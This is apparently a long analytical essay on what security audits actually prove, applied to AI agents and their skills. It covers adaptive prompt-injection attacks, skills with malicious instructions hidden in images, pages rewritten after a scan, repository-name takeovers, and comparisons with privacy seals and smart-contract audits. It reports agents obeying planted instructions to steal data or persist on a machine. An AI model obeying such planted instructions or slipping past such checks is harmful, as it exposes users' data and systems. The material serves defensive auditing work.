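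Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team with members at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They reached success rates above 90% against most of them, although most had originally reported rates near zero. Two defences that add text to the prompt let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the team's adaptive ones. For a third, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. The team chose whichever method it thought most likely to break each defence and assumed ample computing power, so these results apply to a determined attacker rather than a typical one.

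A static rate and an adaptive rate can also count different things. A static rate is usually the share of prepared attacks that work, while an adaptive rate may be the share of targets that an attacker eventually breaks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Edelman, Rando and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. They also broke every model at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. A vendor could therefore accurately advertise the 3% rate even though every model was broken.

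Newer models do much better on the older tests. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, reports that fixed attacks had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025. By autumn 2026, attacks people devised in the Gray Swan Arena, a series of public competitions, succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

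That figure comes from replaying attacks that people developed against other models, which is a weak test. Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of attacks and found that they worked again in 67% of trials against the same model, but in only 12% against a different one. CAISI found that attacks carried over from more robust models to less robust ones, but not the other way round. We should therefore expect a new, stronger model to resist an old collection of attacks, whether or not it would resist an attacker who studied that model.

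Kurakin and colleagues tested models using a group of AI agents that search for attacks together. They wrote 100 scenarios in which the attacker tries to make an agent perform a specific action unrelated to the user's request. The attackers reliably succeeded, even against models that had looked robust on public tests, and every target resisted markedly less when the attacker was more capable. The actions were mostly harmless, and the team had switched off the protections that surround Gemini in Google's products. A deployed product might therefore refuse a harmful action, even if its model were no better at recognising that the order didn't come from the user. An audit report should still name the attacking model, because the results depend on how capable it is.

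### When a pass lowers the untested rate

The 3.7% in the opening example is based on the assumption that the developer's improvements have no effect outside the tested categories. They may also help there, depending on how they work. An agent that learns to recognise particular attacks may be no better at recognising others, but a program around the agent that blocks it from sending files to strangers will stop that kind of theft whatever led the agent to try.

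Improvements of the first kind have a poor record. Nasr and colleagues compare them with image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks didn't protect models against new ones. Generating fresh attacks throughout training did protect them, but only against the types of attack used. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found trained defences brittle when their training examples covered too few strategies. For one small model, the highest attack success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. The researchers ran the adaptive attacks only on 40 cases already known to be vulnerable, which may account for part of the gap.

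Jain and colleagues tested how well one fix carries over to different scenarios. They added a paragraph to the defenders' instructions, advising them to trust the main part of their material over later additions that contradict it. They ran six scenarios, each with 45 battles with the paragraph and 45 without. In the two scenarios about false authority, the paragraph reduced the attackers' wins from 23 of 90 to none. In the other four, their wins fell from 87 of 180 (48%) to 70 of 180 (39%). One of those four, about an earlier user's secret, showed no change, with attackers winning 18 of 45 battles both times.

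An auditor who had tested only the two authority scenarios would have seen 90 battles without a loss, which supports an upper bound of about 3% on the attack success rate. In the other four scenarios, attacks succeeded 39% of the time. The fix carried over slightly to those scenarios, but far too little to justify applying the tested rate to them.

Rules enforced outside the model have done better so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defenses meant to keep secrets against an adaptive attacker. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary program code to check each reply before the user saw it, and it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Such a check covers only replies, so it would not stop an agent from deleting a file.

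In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, which checks each action an agent proposes against a list of permissions. Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically to target Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used one weak model and one hand-written attack, and they describe the result as consistent with such rules being harder to defeat, not as proof of it. They also note that most systems of this type control actions well but are worse at preventing information leaks.

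A pass might also indicate general strength, if agents that do well in one category tend to do well in others. An auditor could check this by comparing many agents. Jain and colleagues had only three defenders, but the one with the lowest overall rate, Opus, was the worst at keeping the secret. Without such a comparison, or measurements in the untested categories before and after the fix, the cautious assumption is that the rate in those categories has not changed.

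### Skills compromised through their pictures

The formula also applies to scanners if we replace the attack success rate with the share of malicious skills that pass the scan. In a hypothetical example, a scanner misses 10% of malicious skills with harmful content in text or code, and all of those with it in an image. If a tenth of malicious skills use images, the scanner misses 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 100% = 19% overall, nearly twice the rate measured on text and code alone. The overall rate rises to 100% if every malicious publisher switches to images.

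*MMSkillRisk* (2026) measured the second part of that sum. The researchers took 28 clean skills that include pictures, such as annotated screenshots, and made 36 compromised versions by putting malicious instructions in the pictures. They ran five public scanners with default settings on both sets.

| Scanner | Clean skills flagged, of 28 | Compromised skills flagged, of 36 | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
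|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 1 | 1 | 1.01 |
| SkillFortify | 2 | 2 | 1.02 |
| GoPlus AgentGuard | 3 | 3 | 1.03 |
| AgentVerus Scanner | 3 | 3 | 1.03 |
| ClawGuard Auditor | 4 | 4 | 1.04 |

The best scanner flagged 11.1% of the compromised skills and 14.3% of the clean ones. When the researchers read the alerts, they found nearly the same ones on a compromised skill as on its clean original, so most of the alerts had nothing to do with the attack. If a skill has a 5% chance of carrying this type of attack, it still has about a 5% chance after passing any of the five scanners. The ratios slightly above 1 are no reason to prefer a skill that failed, because the sets are so small that one alert more or less would change the ratios.

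The scanners mainly inspect text, code and metadata, so the result is expected. It is still a problem for a gate that receives a "Pass" with no statement that the images were not inspected. Publishers can also keep revising a malicious skill until it passes.

The agents offered only partial protection. MMSkillRisk ran 108 tasks on each of nine combinations of a model and the program that lets it act as an agent. The agents attempted the attacker's operation in 43.1% of cases overall. The rate was 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and 81.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. With the same instructions written as plain text, the overall rate was 26.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol's compliance also varied with the attacker's aim, from 67% when the aim was to steal data to 100% when it was to stay on the machine. In 36.5% of all cases, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user would have had little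 reason to suspect anything.

### What Vassilev's proof establishes

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues that an auditor cannot close the gap by adding categories, because no finite set of guardrails is robust against every hostile prompt. Vassilev works at NIST, the US standards institute, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the argument in May 2026.

The argument has three premises. First, all guardrails work by computation. Second, they form a finite set of rules and accept a statement about a prompt only if they can verify a proof of it. Third, prompts can be any length, so there are infinitely many forbidden ones.

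The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It uses the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n*", where *n* is a large number. There are only finitely many programs of length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. If the guardrail could verify it for one of them, a program could search all prompts and proofs until it found a verified case, then output that prompt. This program consists of a fixed part and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, so for large *n* the whole program is shorter than *n*. That contradicts the verified statement, so the guardrail can't verify the statement for any forbidden prompt.

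Vassilev concludes that some hostile prompts will evade any set of guardrails, but this last step is open to objection. The unprovable statement concerns the length of programs, and a guardrail can block the prompt without determining that length. For example, a guardrail that blocks every prompt is finite, and no attack gets past it. The conclusion therefore needs the further condition that the guardrail must also let harmless prompts through.

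*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no guardrail algorithm that checks the programs an agent tries to run can block every dangerous program and nothing else, when "dangerous" depends on what the program does. A finite list of banned programs always misses some dangerous ones.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that looks for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has settled. Running such programs can expose a violation, but no set of rules with checkable evidence can clear every safe program. This gives a mathematical form to Herley's asymmetry between a fail and a pass. A time limit makes the question answerable, but in the worst case only by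 running the program for almost the whole limit.

None of these results gives an attack's success rate or the resources it requires. The theorems do not distinguish an agent that gives way once in a billion attempts from one that gives way every second time, since both are imperfect. Pérez-Acle states that his theorems give no probability of harm, and in simulations with 2.2 million random programs he found that the difficulty comes from programs designed to cause it, not from typical ones. The theorems do rule out a promise of security against all attacks, so nobody can assume that the untested rate in the formula is zero, but its actual value has to come from tests.

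The proof gives attackers no method for finding new attacks, and each new rule may stop prompts that worked before. In NIST's announcement, Vassilev recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails against each one they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

Suppose it takes 2,000 attempts at five cents each to find an attack that works, and a success brings in $500 (the figures are invented). The attacker spends $100 and makes a profit. If an update raises the number to 20,000 attempts, the attacker spends $1,000 and loses money. But if the same attack works on ten victims, the cost per victim is $100 again. This is a realistic worry because Edelman and colleagues found strategies that worked on 21 of the competition's 41 tasks and on several families of models.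 A developer should therefore compare the cost of finding an attack with the total it would bring in from all the systems it works on.

### How to test beyond the known attacks

An auditor should list every attack category that could apply to the agent before choosing which to test. The report then marks each category as tested or untested and gives the number of attempts and successes for those tested. An untested category stays on the list with no result, so that a reader cannot mistake it for one where no attack succeeded. Categories should reflect how attacks work, not where they take place. In CAISI's tests, attacks developed in one simulated workplace also succeeded in three others, so a list by workplace would have counted one weakness as four.

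The auditor holds back some attack categories. The developer learns about the others in advance and strengthens the agent against them, and the auditor measures the attack success rate in every category before and after. Suppose the rate starts at 10% everywhere and falls to 1% in the known categories and 7% in the held-back ones. The best estimate for untested attacks is then 7%. If 70% of attacks fall in the known categories, the overall rate is 2.8%, but it rises to 7% if attackers move entirely outside those categories. If the held-back rate had stayed at 10%, the improvements would not have carried over at all, and the overall rate with the same 70% share would be 3.7%.

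If 21 of 300 held-back attempts succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 4.6% to 10.5%, so the auditor could not rule out that nothing had improved and would need more attempts. Choosing the held-back categories at random is best, since an auditor who picks them may pick easy ones. Attacks from public collections are unsuitable because the developer may already have trained on them. A held-back category can be used only once, because the developer will prepare for it after reading the report. The auditor thought of every held-back category, so an entirely new kind of attack may succeed more often.

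The audit report should state what adaptive attackers knew and what budget they had, including the number of attempts, the time, the computing power and the attacking model. Against one defence, Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge. The report should also give success rates for several budgets, because a single figure can mislead. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, where the attack success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate after a hundred would have been 99%, so an auditor can't work out the later figures from the first.

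Using several attackers also helps, as does using people as well as programs. Jain and colleagues found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks with three attacking models as with the best one alone, though the three models also ran three times as many battles. In a selection of cases from Nasr and colleagues' study, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

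If an adaptive attacker never succeeds, the auditor should check that it was capable of succeeding. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist planted instructions, describes an attempt to test its defence with an attack program that improves by learning which attempts come closer to working. For most combinations of model and defence, every attempt scored zero, so the program had nothing to learn from. The paper therefore claims robustness only against static attacks, and warns that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". An auditor can check the attacker by running it with the same budget against a weaker agent that others have already broken. If it cannot break that agent either, the auditor should report the category as untested against adaptive attacks.

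## What has happened to systems and companies that passed

Records of real incidents include the kinds of attack that audits leave out. Comparing certified and uncertified systems gives

apparent risk removed = 1 − (incident rate among those that passed / incident rate among those that did not).

In practice the second group consists mostly of firms that never applied, not of firms that failed.

### When careful firms apply, and when risky ones do

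Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of certified firms and 5% of uncertified firms suffer a breach in a year. The formula gives a 60% reduction in risk, (5 − 2) / 5. But firms that pay for an audit may already take more care than others. If 3% of the certified firms would have been breached without the audit, it reduced their risk by only 33%, and the rest of the gap exists because the firms that applied were already at lower risk.

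Selection can also hide a benefit. Firms may seek audits because they hold a lot of money and attract thieves. If certified and uncertified firms both have an incident rate of 5%, the audits appear to have had no effect. But if the certified firms would have had a rate of 8% without the audits, the audits prevented 37.5% of their incidents.

Someone choosing between a certified firm and an uncertified one can use the 60% difference in risk, because the reason for it doesn't matter to them. But requiring the certificate changes which firms apply for it, because careless firms then need it too. If the audit removes a third of their risk, their rate falls from 5% to 3.3%, rather than to the 2% that a 60% reduction would give.

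### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong sites

Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared websites that displayed a privacy seal with other popular sites, about half a million in all. His ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose programs visited sites, entered a different e-mail address in each registration form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed any software on offer to check for spyware.

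TRUSTe was then the best-known issuer of seals. SiteAdvisor rated 50 of the 924 sites TRUSTe had certified (5.4%) as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. The apparent risk removed is therefore about −120%. In the terms used earlier for scanners, an untrustworthy site was 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to hold the seal, so the seal should have made visitors more suspicious.

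The seal probably didn't make any site worse. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves, so a site that sent spam could get the seal about as easily as an honest one, and had more to gain from looking honest. The membership also seems to have worsened over time. By Edelman's count, none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. He applied recent ratings to the old membership lists, which assumes that sites had not changed their behaviour. (The 5.4% is higher because it covers only members among the most visited sites.)

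Certification was still associated with untrustworthiness when Edelman looked only at sites with forms and downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests and are also more likely to want a seal. His use of SiteAdvisor's ratings is more open to dispute. He sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and TRUSTe's rules allowed some practices that SiteAdvisor penalised, such as sending hundreds of e-mails a week. TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that one of the four sites he had singled out had never held the seal and had appeared on its customer list by mistake. But harsh ratings would raise the rate of untrustworthy sites in both the certified and uncertified groups, so harshness alone doesn't explain why certified sites did worse.

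BBBOnLine sold a competing seal and checked applicants in more detail. SiteAdvisor rated 3 of the 287 sites with the seal (1.0%) untrustworthy, an apparent 58% reduction in risk. With only three cases, the true rate could be as high as 3%, so the seal may have made no difference. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate linked the seal to higher risk and was even worse than TRUSTe's, though too imprecise to be significant. Across all sites, the gap between TRUSTe's 5.4% and BBBOnLine's 1.0% is harder to attribute to chance.

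### Payment-card scanners that passed a flawed shop

Privacy seals were voluntary, but an online shop that takes card payments generally has to show its bank that it meets the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS. This includes passing a remote scan every quarter. Because careful and careless shops both have to apply, a pass is useful mainly if the scan itself can distinguish between them.

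For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020), Rahaman, Wang and Yao built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws. A remote scan could in principle find 29 of them, and the standard required a merchant to fix 26 of those 29 before certification. They ordered scans from six companies, whose names they withheld. After each scan, they fixed only what the company required and had the shop scanned again, until it passed.

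| Scanner | Approved by the card industry's council | Flaws found at first, of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 1 and 4 (same scanning system) | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

A bank that sees only "passed" can't tell a shop with 7 of these flaws from one with 25. No scanner detected that the shop sent login details without encryption, or that either of two login forms let an attacker send commands to the database. The rule for passing was also too weak. All six scanners detected that the database was open to the internet, which the industry's guidelines treat as grounds for failure, but four still passed the shop. The strictest scanner also raised a false alarm, and the researchers had to rewrite harmless code to pass.

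Rahaman and colleagues then checked 1,203 live shops with their own, less intrusive scanner and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. They assumed most of these shops had passed a scan, because banks require one, but did not confirm it. The flaws also varied widely. The most common, in 63% of shops, was a missing check on whether scripts loaded from other sites had been altered. Only 14% failed to redirect visitors to an encrypted connection, and 5% left a database port open.

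These are counts of flaws rather than break-ins, so they don't measure how much risk was removed. Even a perfect remote scan would also have missed some weaknesses. The retailer Target had passed a PCI DSS assessment when, in 2013, it lost the details of 40 million cards through weaknesses inside its network, which remote scans do not examine.

### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials, a certificate backed by the UK government, has the most favourable record of the four. It covers five groups of technical controls meant to reduce the impact of common attacks. DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, describes the basic certificate as a verified self-assessment. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent tests on a sample of the organisation's systems.

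On the scheme's tenth anniversary in 2024, a minister announced that organisations with the certificate were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without it, according to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*. *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), by CyberSmart, which has a commercial interest in the scheme, attributes an earlier figure of 80% to the NCSC's annual review for 2023 and says it compares certified organisations with uncertified ones that had the same insurance policy. This is better than comparing insured and uninsured firms, but it doesn't remove selection bias. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate, fewer than 1%, and such a small minority may well be unusually careful.

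Careful organizations may be more likely to get certified, which could explain part of the 92% difference in claims. If certificate holders would have made half as many claims as the others anyway, the certificate still cut their claims by 84%, from 50% to 8% of the others' rate. If the certificate had no effect, its holders would have made 92% fewer claims even without it. Carefulness alone would rarely make that much difference, so the controls probably prevented some incidents, provided the 92% figure is based on enough claims.

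That condition matters because claims are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that an insurer expected 25 claims from certified organisations and received 2. That is also a 92% reduction, but its 95% interval runs from 71% to 99%. A change from 80% to 92% in about a year could therefore be due to chance.

Insurance claims also include only the incidents that someone noticed and reported. CyberSmart notes that many certification providers include insurance with the certificate, often for free. A small firm insured this way may be less likely to remember its cover and claim after an attack than one that chose and paid for a policy, which would make the certificate look more effective than it is.

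The UK government's official overview, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, attributes the 92% figure to organisations "with the Cyber Essentials controls in place". An automated check for the certificate can't verify that the controls are still in place, and under the basic version of the scheme, nobody outside the organisation has tested them.

### Audited and unaudited smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers money under fixed rules. Decentralised finance (DeFi) services, known as protocols, are made of these programs, and many developers hire a firm to audit the code before launch. Thefts are usually public, so researchers can compare audited protocols with unaudited ones.

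*SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on DeFi, compared attack rates for audited and unaudited protocols, using 776 protocols on two blockchains. Attackers had hit 23 of the 563 audited protocols (4.1%) and 33 of the 213 unaudited ones (15.5%), so the rate was 74% lower among audited protocols. The survey calls this result a rough approximation. It checked audit status only after the attacks, so a protocol that hired an auditor because of a theft counts as audited. That error makes audits look less effective, so it can't explain the lower rate. Audited protocols may also have had better-funded or more careful teams, which could explain some of the difference because the comparison doesn't adjust for it.

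A larger study, *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025), had a much less favourable result. It covered 4,108 protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025. About 46% were audited before launch, and about 4% were hacked within six months of launch. Before correction for selection, audited protocols were more likely to be hacked than unaudited ones. Protocols that depended on outside data or ran on several blockchains, both of which create extra risks, were also more likely to hire an auditor.

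Landsman and colleagues tried two ways of removing this effect. They first matched each audited protocol with an unaudited one that had similar features, and the difference in hacks was no longer significant. They then used an August 2022 FBI announcement that advised investors to check whether a protocol had been audited. The announcement led more investor-governed protocols to get audits, presumably for reasons unrelated to how weak their code was. If audits prevented hacks, these protocols should have suffered fewer afterwards, but the analysis found no significant effect. With only about 200 hacked protocols in the data, both methods could have missed a modest benefit.

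The type of auditor may matter more than whether a project was audited at all. Two of the study's three corrections for selection suggest that the auditors with the largest market shares reduced hacks, while the third showed no significant effect. One of the favourable results relies on the release of ChatGPT, after which teams with public code hired top auditors less often. That method is valid only if ChatGPT affected hacks solely through the choice of auditor. If it also helped attackers find flaws in public code, the method overstates how much top auditors reduced hacks.

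The study also found evidence for bug bounties, where a protocol pays outside researchers for each flaw they report in the live system. In a simple comparison, protocols with a bounty were 0.4 percentage points less likely to be hacked. After the correction for selection, the estimated reduction was 28 points, which can't be taken literally because only about 4% of protocols are hacked in their first six months. At most, the estimate is evidence that bounties reduce the chance of a hack.

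Newer studies start with incidents and count how many hit audited protocols. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) found that 105 of 218 incidents over four years, or 48%, hit protocols with at least one public audit. To tell whether audited protocols were hit at a lower rate, we also need the share of all protocols that had audits. If that share was 46%, as in Landsman and colleagues' sample, attackers hit audited and unaudited protocols at about the same rate. If it was 80%, the rate for audited protocols was 77% lower.

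Victim counts are more useful for finding out how attackers got in. In *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026) examined 135 incidents from the first half of 2026 and found a public audit before the attack in 68. In 46 of those 68, the attack used a route outside the scope of every audit they could identify. The route was within at least one audit's scope in 20 cases, and 2 were unclear. Even if the auditors had found every flaw in the code they reviewed, the audits could have prevented at most 22 of the 68 incidents.

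Larger thefts show the same pattern. Of the twelve largest incidents at audited protocols in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, nine had causes that a code audit does not normally cover, such as phishing, stolen keys or a compromised supplier. The other three involved flaws that auditors look for, but the affected code had changed since the audit, was outside its scope or had not been fully reviewed. In most of these cases, the auditors may have done what they were paid to do, while users took "audited" to describe the whole service.

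### Why some passes tell more than others

The two privacy seals are the closest thing here to a controlled comparison. TRUSTe and BBBOnLine sold similar seals to similar businesses at a similar maximum price, around $7,000 to $8,000 a year, but BBBOnLine's was harder to get because applicants had to join a local business bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. This seems to have kept bad sites out, but it was slow. BBBOnLine reported on its website that it had issued only 631 privacy seals, and the programme later closed to new applicants. A marketplace with tens of thousands of skills would face the same difficulty if people had to investigate each publisher.

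A pass is also weak evidence if hardly anyone can fail. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years and required no changes from members in response to the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards. Smart-contract audits have a different problem, because the auditor usually lists findings and repairs instead of giving a pass or fail. A gate that accepts any "audited" protocol would accept one even if its developers had ignored every finding.

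Certifiers seldom lose much when they make a mistake. In their terms, TRUSTe told users not to rely on its certificates and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability. Landsman and colleagues found that a smart-contract auditor lost about 4.2 percentage points of market share in the three months after a hack at a client, roughly a fifth of a top firm's average share, but they found no detectable loss after six months. Bounties may look better in the same data because bounty hunters are paid only for finding a flaw, while auditors on a fixed fee earn the same whether or not they find anything. None of the schemes here is a test of the claim by AIUC's founders that selling insurance on certified agents makes a certifier strict.

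How well the controls match the attacks may matter even more than how strictly they are checked. The basic Cyber Essentials certificate rests on self-assessment, as TRUSTe's seal largely did, yet its claims record is far better. Its controls are aimed at common attacks, and an organisation that answers honestly has to put them in place. TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy policies and disclosure, so a site could follow them all and still install adware. The schemes differ in too many ways to measure how much each factor contributes.

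None of these studies covers AI agents, and their percentages can't be used as the incident rate of certified agents. A comparable figure would require counts of certified agents and similar uncertified ones, a common definition of an incident, and a record, made before any incident, of whether each agent was certified. If certification cut the yearly incident rate from 4% to 2%, researchers would need to follow about 1,100 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An insurer that covered certified and uncertified agents under the same policy could collect such data, as was done for organisations in the 80% comparison for Cyber Essentials.

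## How long a pass stays valid

A gate relies on an audit result some time after the auditor checked the system. Anyone who can change the system in between benefits from a check that no longer describes it, a weakness security engineers call a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) calls the pattern "checked once, trusted forever" and gives as one example a skill package whose signature the software checks only at installation.

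A harmless skill can turn malicious only if its files or something it loads changes. But an agent can become easier to attack even when its owner's files stay the same, because the provider replaced the model or someone invented a new attack.

### Files that change after approval

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, traced 84,200 skills on GitHub and found that 83.1% of successive changes came within a week of each other. This figure can overstate how many passes are out of date after a week, because the sample includes only skills with more than three recorded changes, and changes come in bursts. If a skill has nine one-day intervals between changes and then one of 91 days, 90% of its intervals are short, but an audit on a random day has a 91% chance of falling in the long one. Huang and colleagues think that developers adjust a skill quickly after its release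 and then leave it alone. A pass from a scan at publication is therefore likely to go out of date sooner than one from a later scan.

Updates meant to improve security also need a new check. Huang and colleagues examined 876 of them with two scanners. Cisco's scanner produced fewer high or critical findings after 15.2% of these updates and more after 12.5%. Snyk's produced fewer after 10.8% and more after 7.3%. Some of the increases may be false alarms.

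A user's approval of a skill usually covers later versions too. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) points out that the approval attaches to the skill's identity instead of to particular files, so an altered skill inherits it and the user is not notified.

### The page that AIR rewrote

In June 2026 the security firm AIR demonstrated an attack that left a skill's own files unchanged. The skill, brand-landingpage, was presented as a way to build web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. Its instructions were to install a Stitch component by following documentation on an outside website, which AIR controlled. At first the link led to Google's real documentation, and every scanner AIR tried passed the skill. AIR got the skill into a popular marketplace repository, advertised it on Instagram and later replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only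 sent AIR the user's e-mail address.

AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents. The Hacker News cautions that nobody has confirmed this figure and that AIR is launching a managed skill marketplace, so it benefits from alarm about existing marketplaces. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* makes the same points. The method doesn't depend on the number, because the scanners examined only the package.

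One of the passes is still on record. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026) shows that Gen rated the skill "SAFE" on 23 April. Gen noticed the link but described the site as "the vendor's domain" and the installation as standard. Google, which makes Stitch, did not own the site, so part of the failure was already there on the day of the audit. On 2 May Gen passed a skill of the same name from another repository, and the second entry describes weaker protection against planted instructions than the first. Neither entry includes a hash, so a reader can't tell whether Gen examined the same files twice.

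### Repository names that strangers could claim

A stranger can also take over the address a skill is downloaded from. When a developer renames a GitHub account, GitHub forwards the old address to the new one. If a stranger then registers the old account name and creates a repository with the old name, the address leads to the stranger's files. GitHub prevents this only for repositories that had more than a certain number of downloads.

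Holzbauer and colleagues report in *Malicious Or Not* (2026) that seven abandoned repository addresses were open to such a takeover. These addresses affected 121 listed skills, 77 on skills.sh and 44 on SkillsDirectory. The researchers registered and kept the old account names so nobody else could use them, and told the marketplaces. They tested only addresses that forwarded to repositories with at least five stars, so there may have been more vulnerable addresses. Most of the skills had few users. Those on skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads and a maximum of 2,032.

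Both marketplaces' installation tools fetch skills from GitHub, so a new user could have received a stranger's files under a listing that looked unchanged. ClawHub hosts the files itself, which reduces this risk but doesn't help if an attacker steals the publisher's account and uploads a malicious update.

### Fixing what the pass covers

The auditor publishes a hash of the files it examined, and the agent's software detects changes by recomputing the hash whenever it loads the skill. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SIGIL that does this. The researchers made 250 altered copies of 50 approved skills, and SIGIL blocked all of them from loading. A hash comparison should catch every change, so the test mainly confirms that the software works. Looking up and checking the record took between 52 and 158 milliseconds on average,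 depending on the database.

A new version needs a new audit, which can also be wrong. When Shen and colleagues submitted the altered copies as updates, the auditors rejected 95.1%, so about one in twenty would have passed. SIGIL keeps the old version available until the new audit is finished, so users remain exposed to any weakness the update repairs. If an agent edits a skill, *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) requires a new check before the next session.

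A hash of the skill's folder covers only the files in that folder. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examined 549 public skills. Of these, 67 contained links to something outside their own folder, and none had a field listing its dependencies. In the paper's main example, a user approves a payment skill that relies on a helper skill. The helper then updates itself and changes the payment's recipient, while the signature on the payment skill remains valid.

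A gate could refuse any component that fetches instructions when it runs. This would have stopped AIR's skill, but would also stop many legitimate ones. Li and colleagues cite a survey in which 17,822 of 142,836 skills, about one in eight, referred to untrusted outside instructions. Publishers can often avoid the problem by copying the documentation into the package and naming exact versions of the software it needs. If the content has to stay outside, the gate must check it at every fetch and give the agent the checked copy, because the page may have changed if the agent downloads it again.

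Zhu and Wang propose computing one hash over the skill and everything it uses, including helper skills, packages, tools and models, and recomputing it immediately before an action with lasting effects. If the hash differs, the system refuses the action or asks for approval again. Their proof assumes that the software finds every dependency and that no action bypasses the check. Their tests used 40 prepared cases without a live model. Remote services are still a weak point, because the operator can replace the program without changing its web address.

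### Withdrawing a pass

Auditors also need a way to revoke a pass. If the auditor signs the verdict together with the hash, a gate can verify who issued it and for which files. But the signature remains valid even after the auditor discovers a mistake, so the gate must also check whether the pass has been revoked. *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for agents that work with one another, rejects a signed skill description if it has expired or appears on a revocation list. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) requires revocations to distinguish a release that was once valid from one that never met the rules. If the release never met the rules, someone should also investigate what the component did while it had the pass.

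The delay depends on how often the gate checks the revocation list. If an auditor takes 12 hours to revoke a pass and the gate checks the list once a day, a malicious skill can keep running for up to 36 hours after it is discovered. The gate also needs a rule for when it can't reach the list. Refusing every skill stops legitimate work, but letting skills run unchecked gives attackers a reason to block the connection.

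Removing a listing does not remove existing copies. Li and colleagues describe a campaign in which the hosting platforms took down the malicious skills within twelve hours of being told, but copies survived in other repositories, on listing sites and on users' machines. A gate that blocks revoked hashes would stop identical copies, but an attacker could change one character to get a new hash. The gate would stop altered copies too if it admitted only hashes with a current pass.

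Even deleting the skill may not stop the attack. Guo and colleagues found one skill, project-init, that needed to run only once. After that, every session of the agent fetched and ran the attacker's code, whether or not the user opened the skill again.

An expiry date limits the damage from changes that nobody noticed. It gives no protection before that date, and it forces a retest even if nothing has changed.

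### What should trigger a retest

*Agent Skill Security* (2026) treats every update as a new submission to the marketplace, with fresh checks on the skill's origin, dependencies and permissions. An agent also needs to recheck a pass after events other than updates.

| Change | How a gate can notice it | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The component's files | Their hash differs | The scan |
| A page, package or helper skill that it loads | The hash of the loaded content differs | The scan, with that content included |
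| Ownership of the source | The host's permanent account or repository number differs | The check on the publisher, and the scan |
| The model beneath an agent | The version number differs | The attack test |
| Tools, permissions or standing instructions | The hash of the settings differs | Attacks that use the new abilities |
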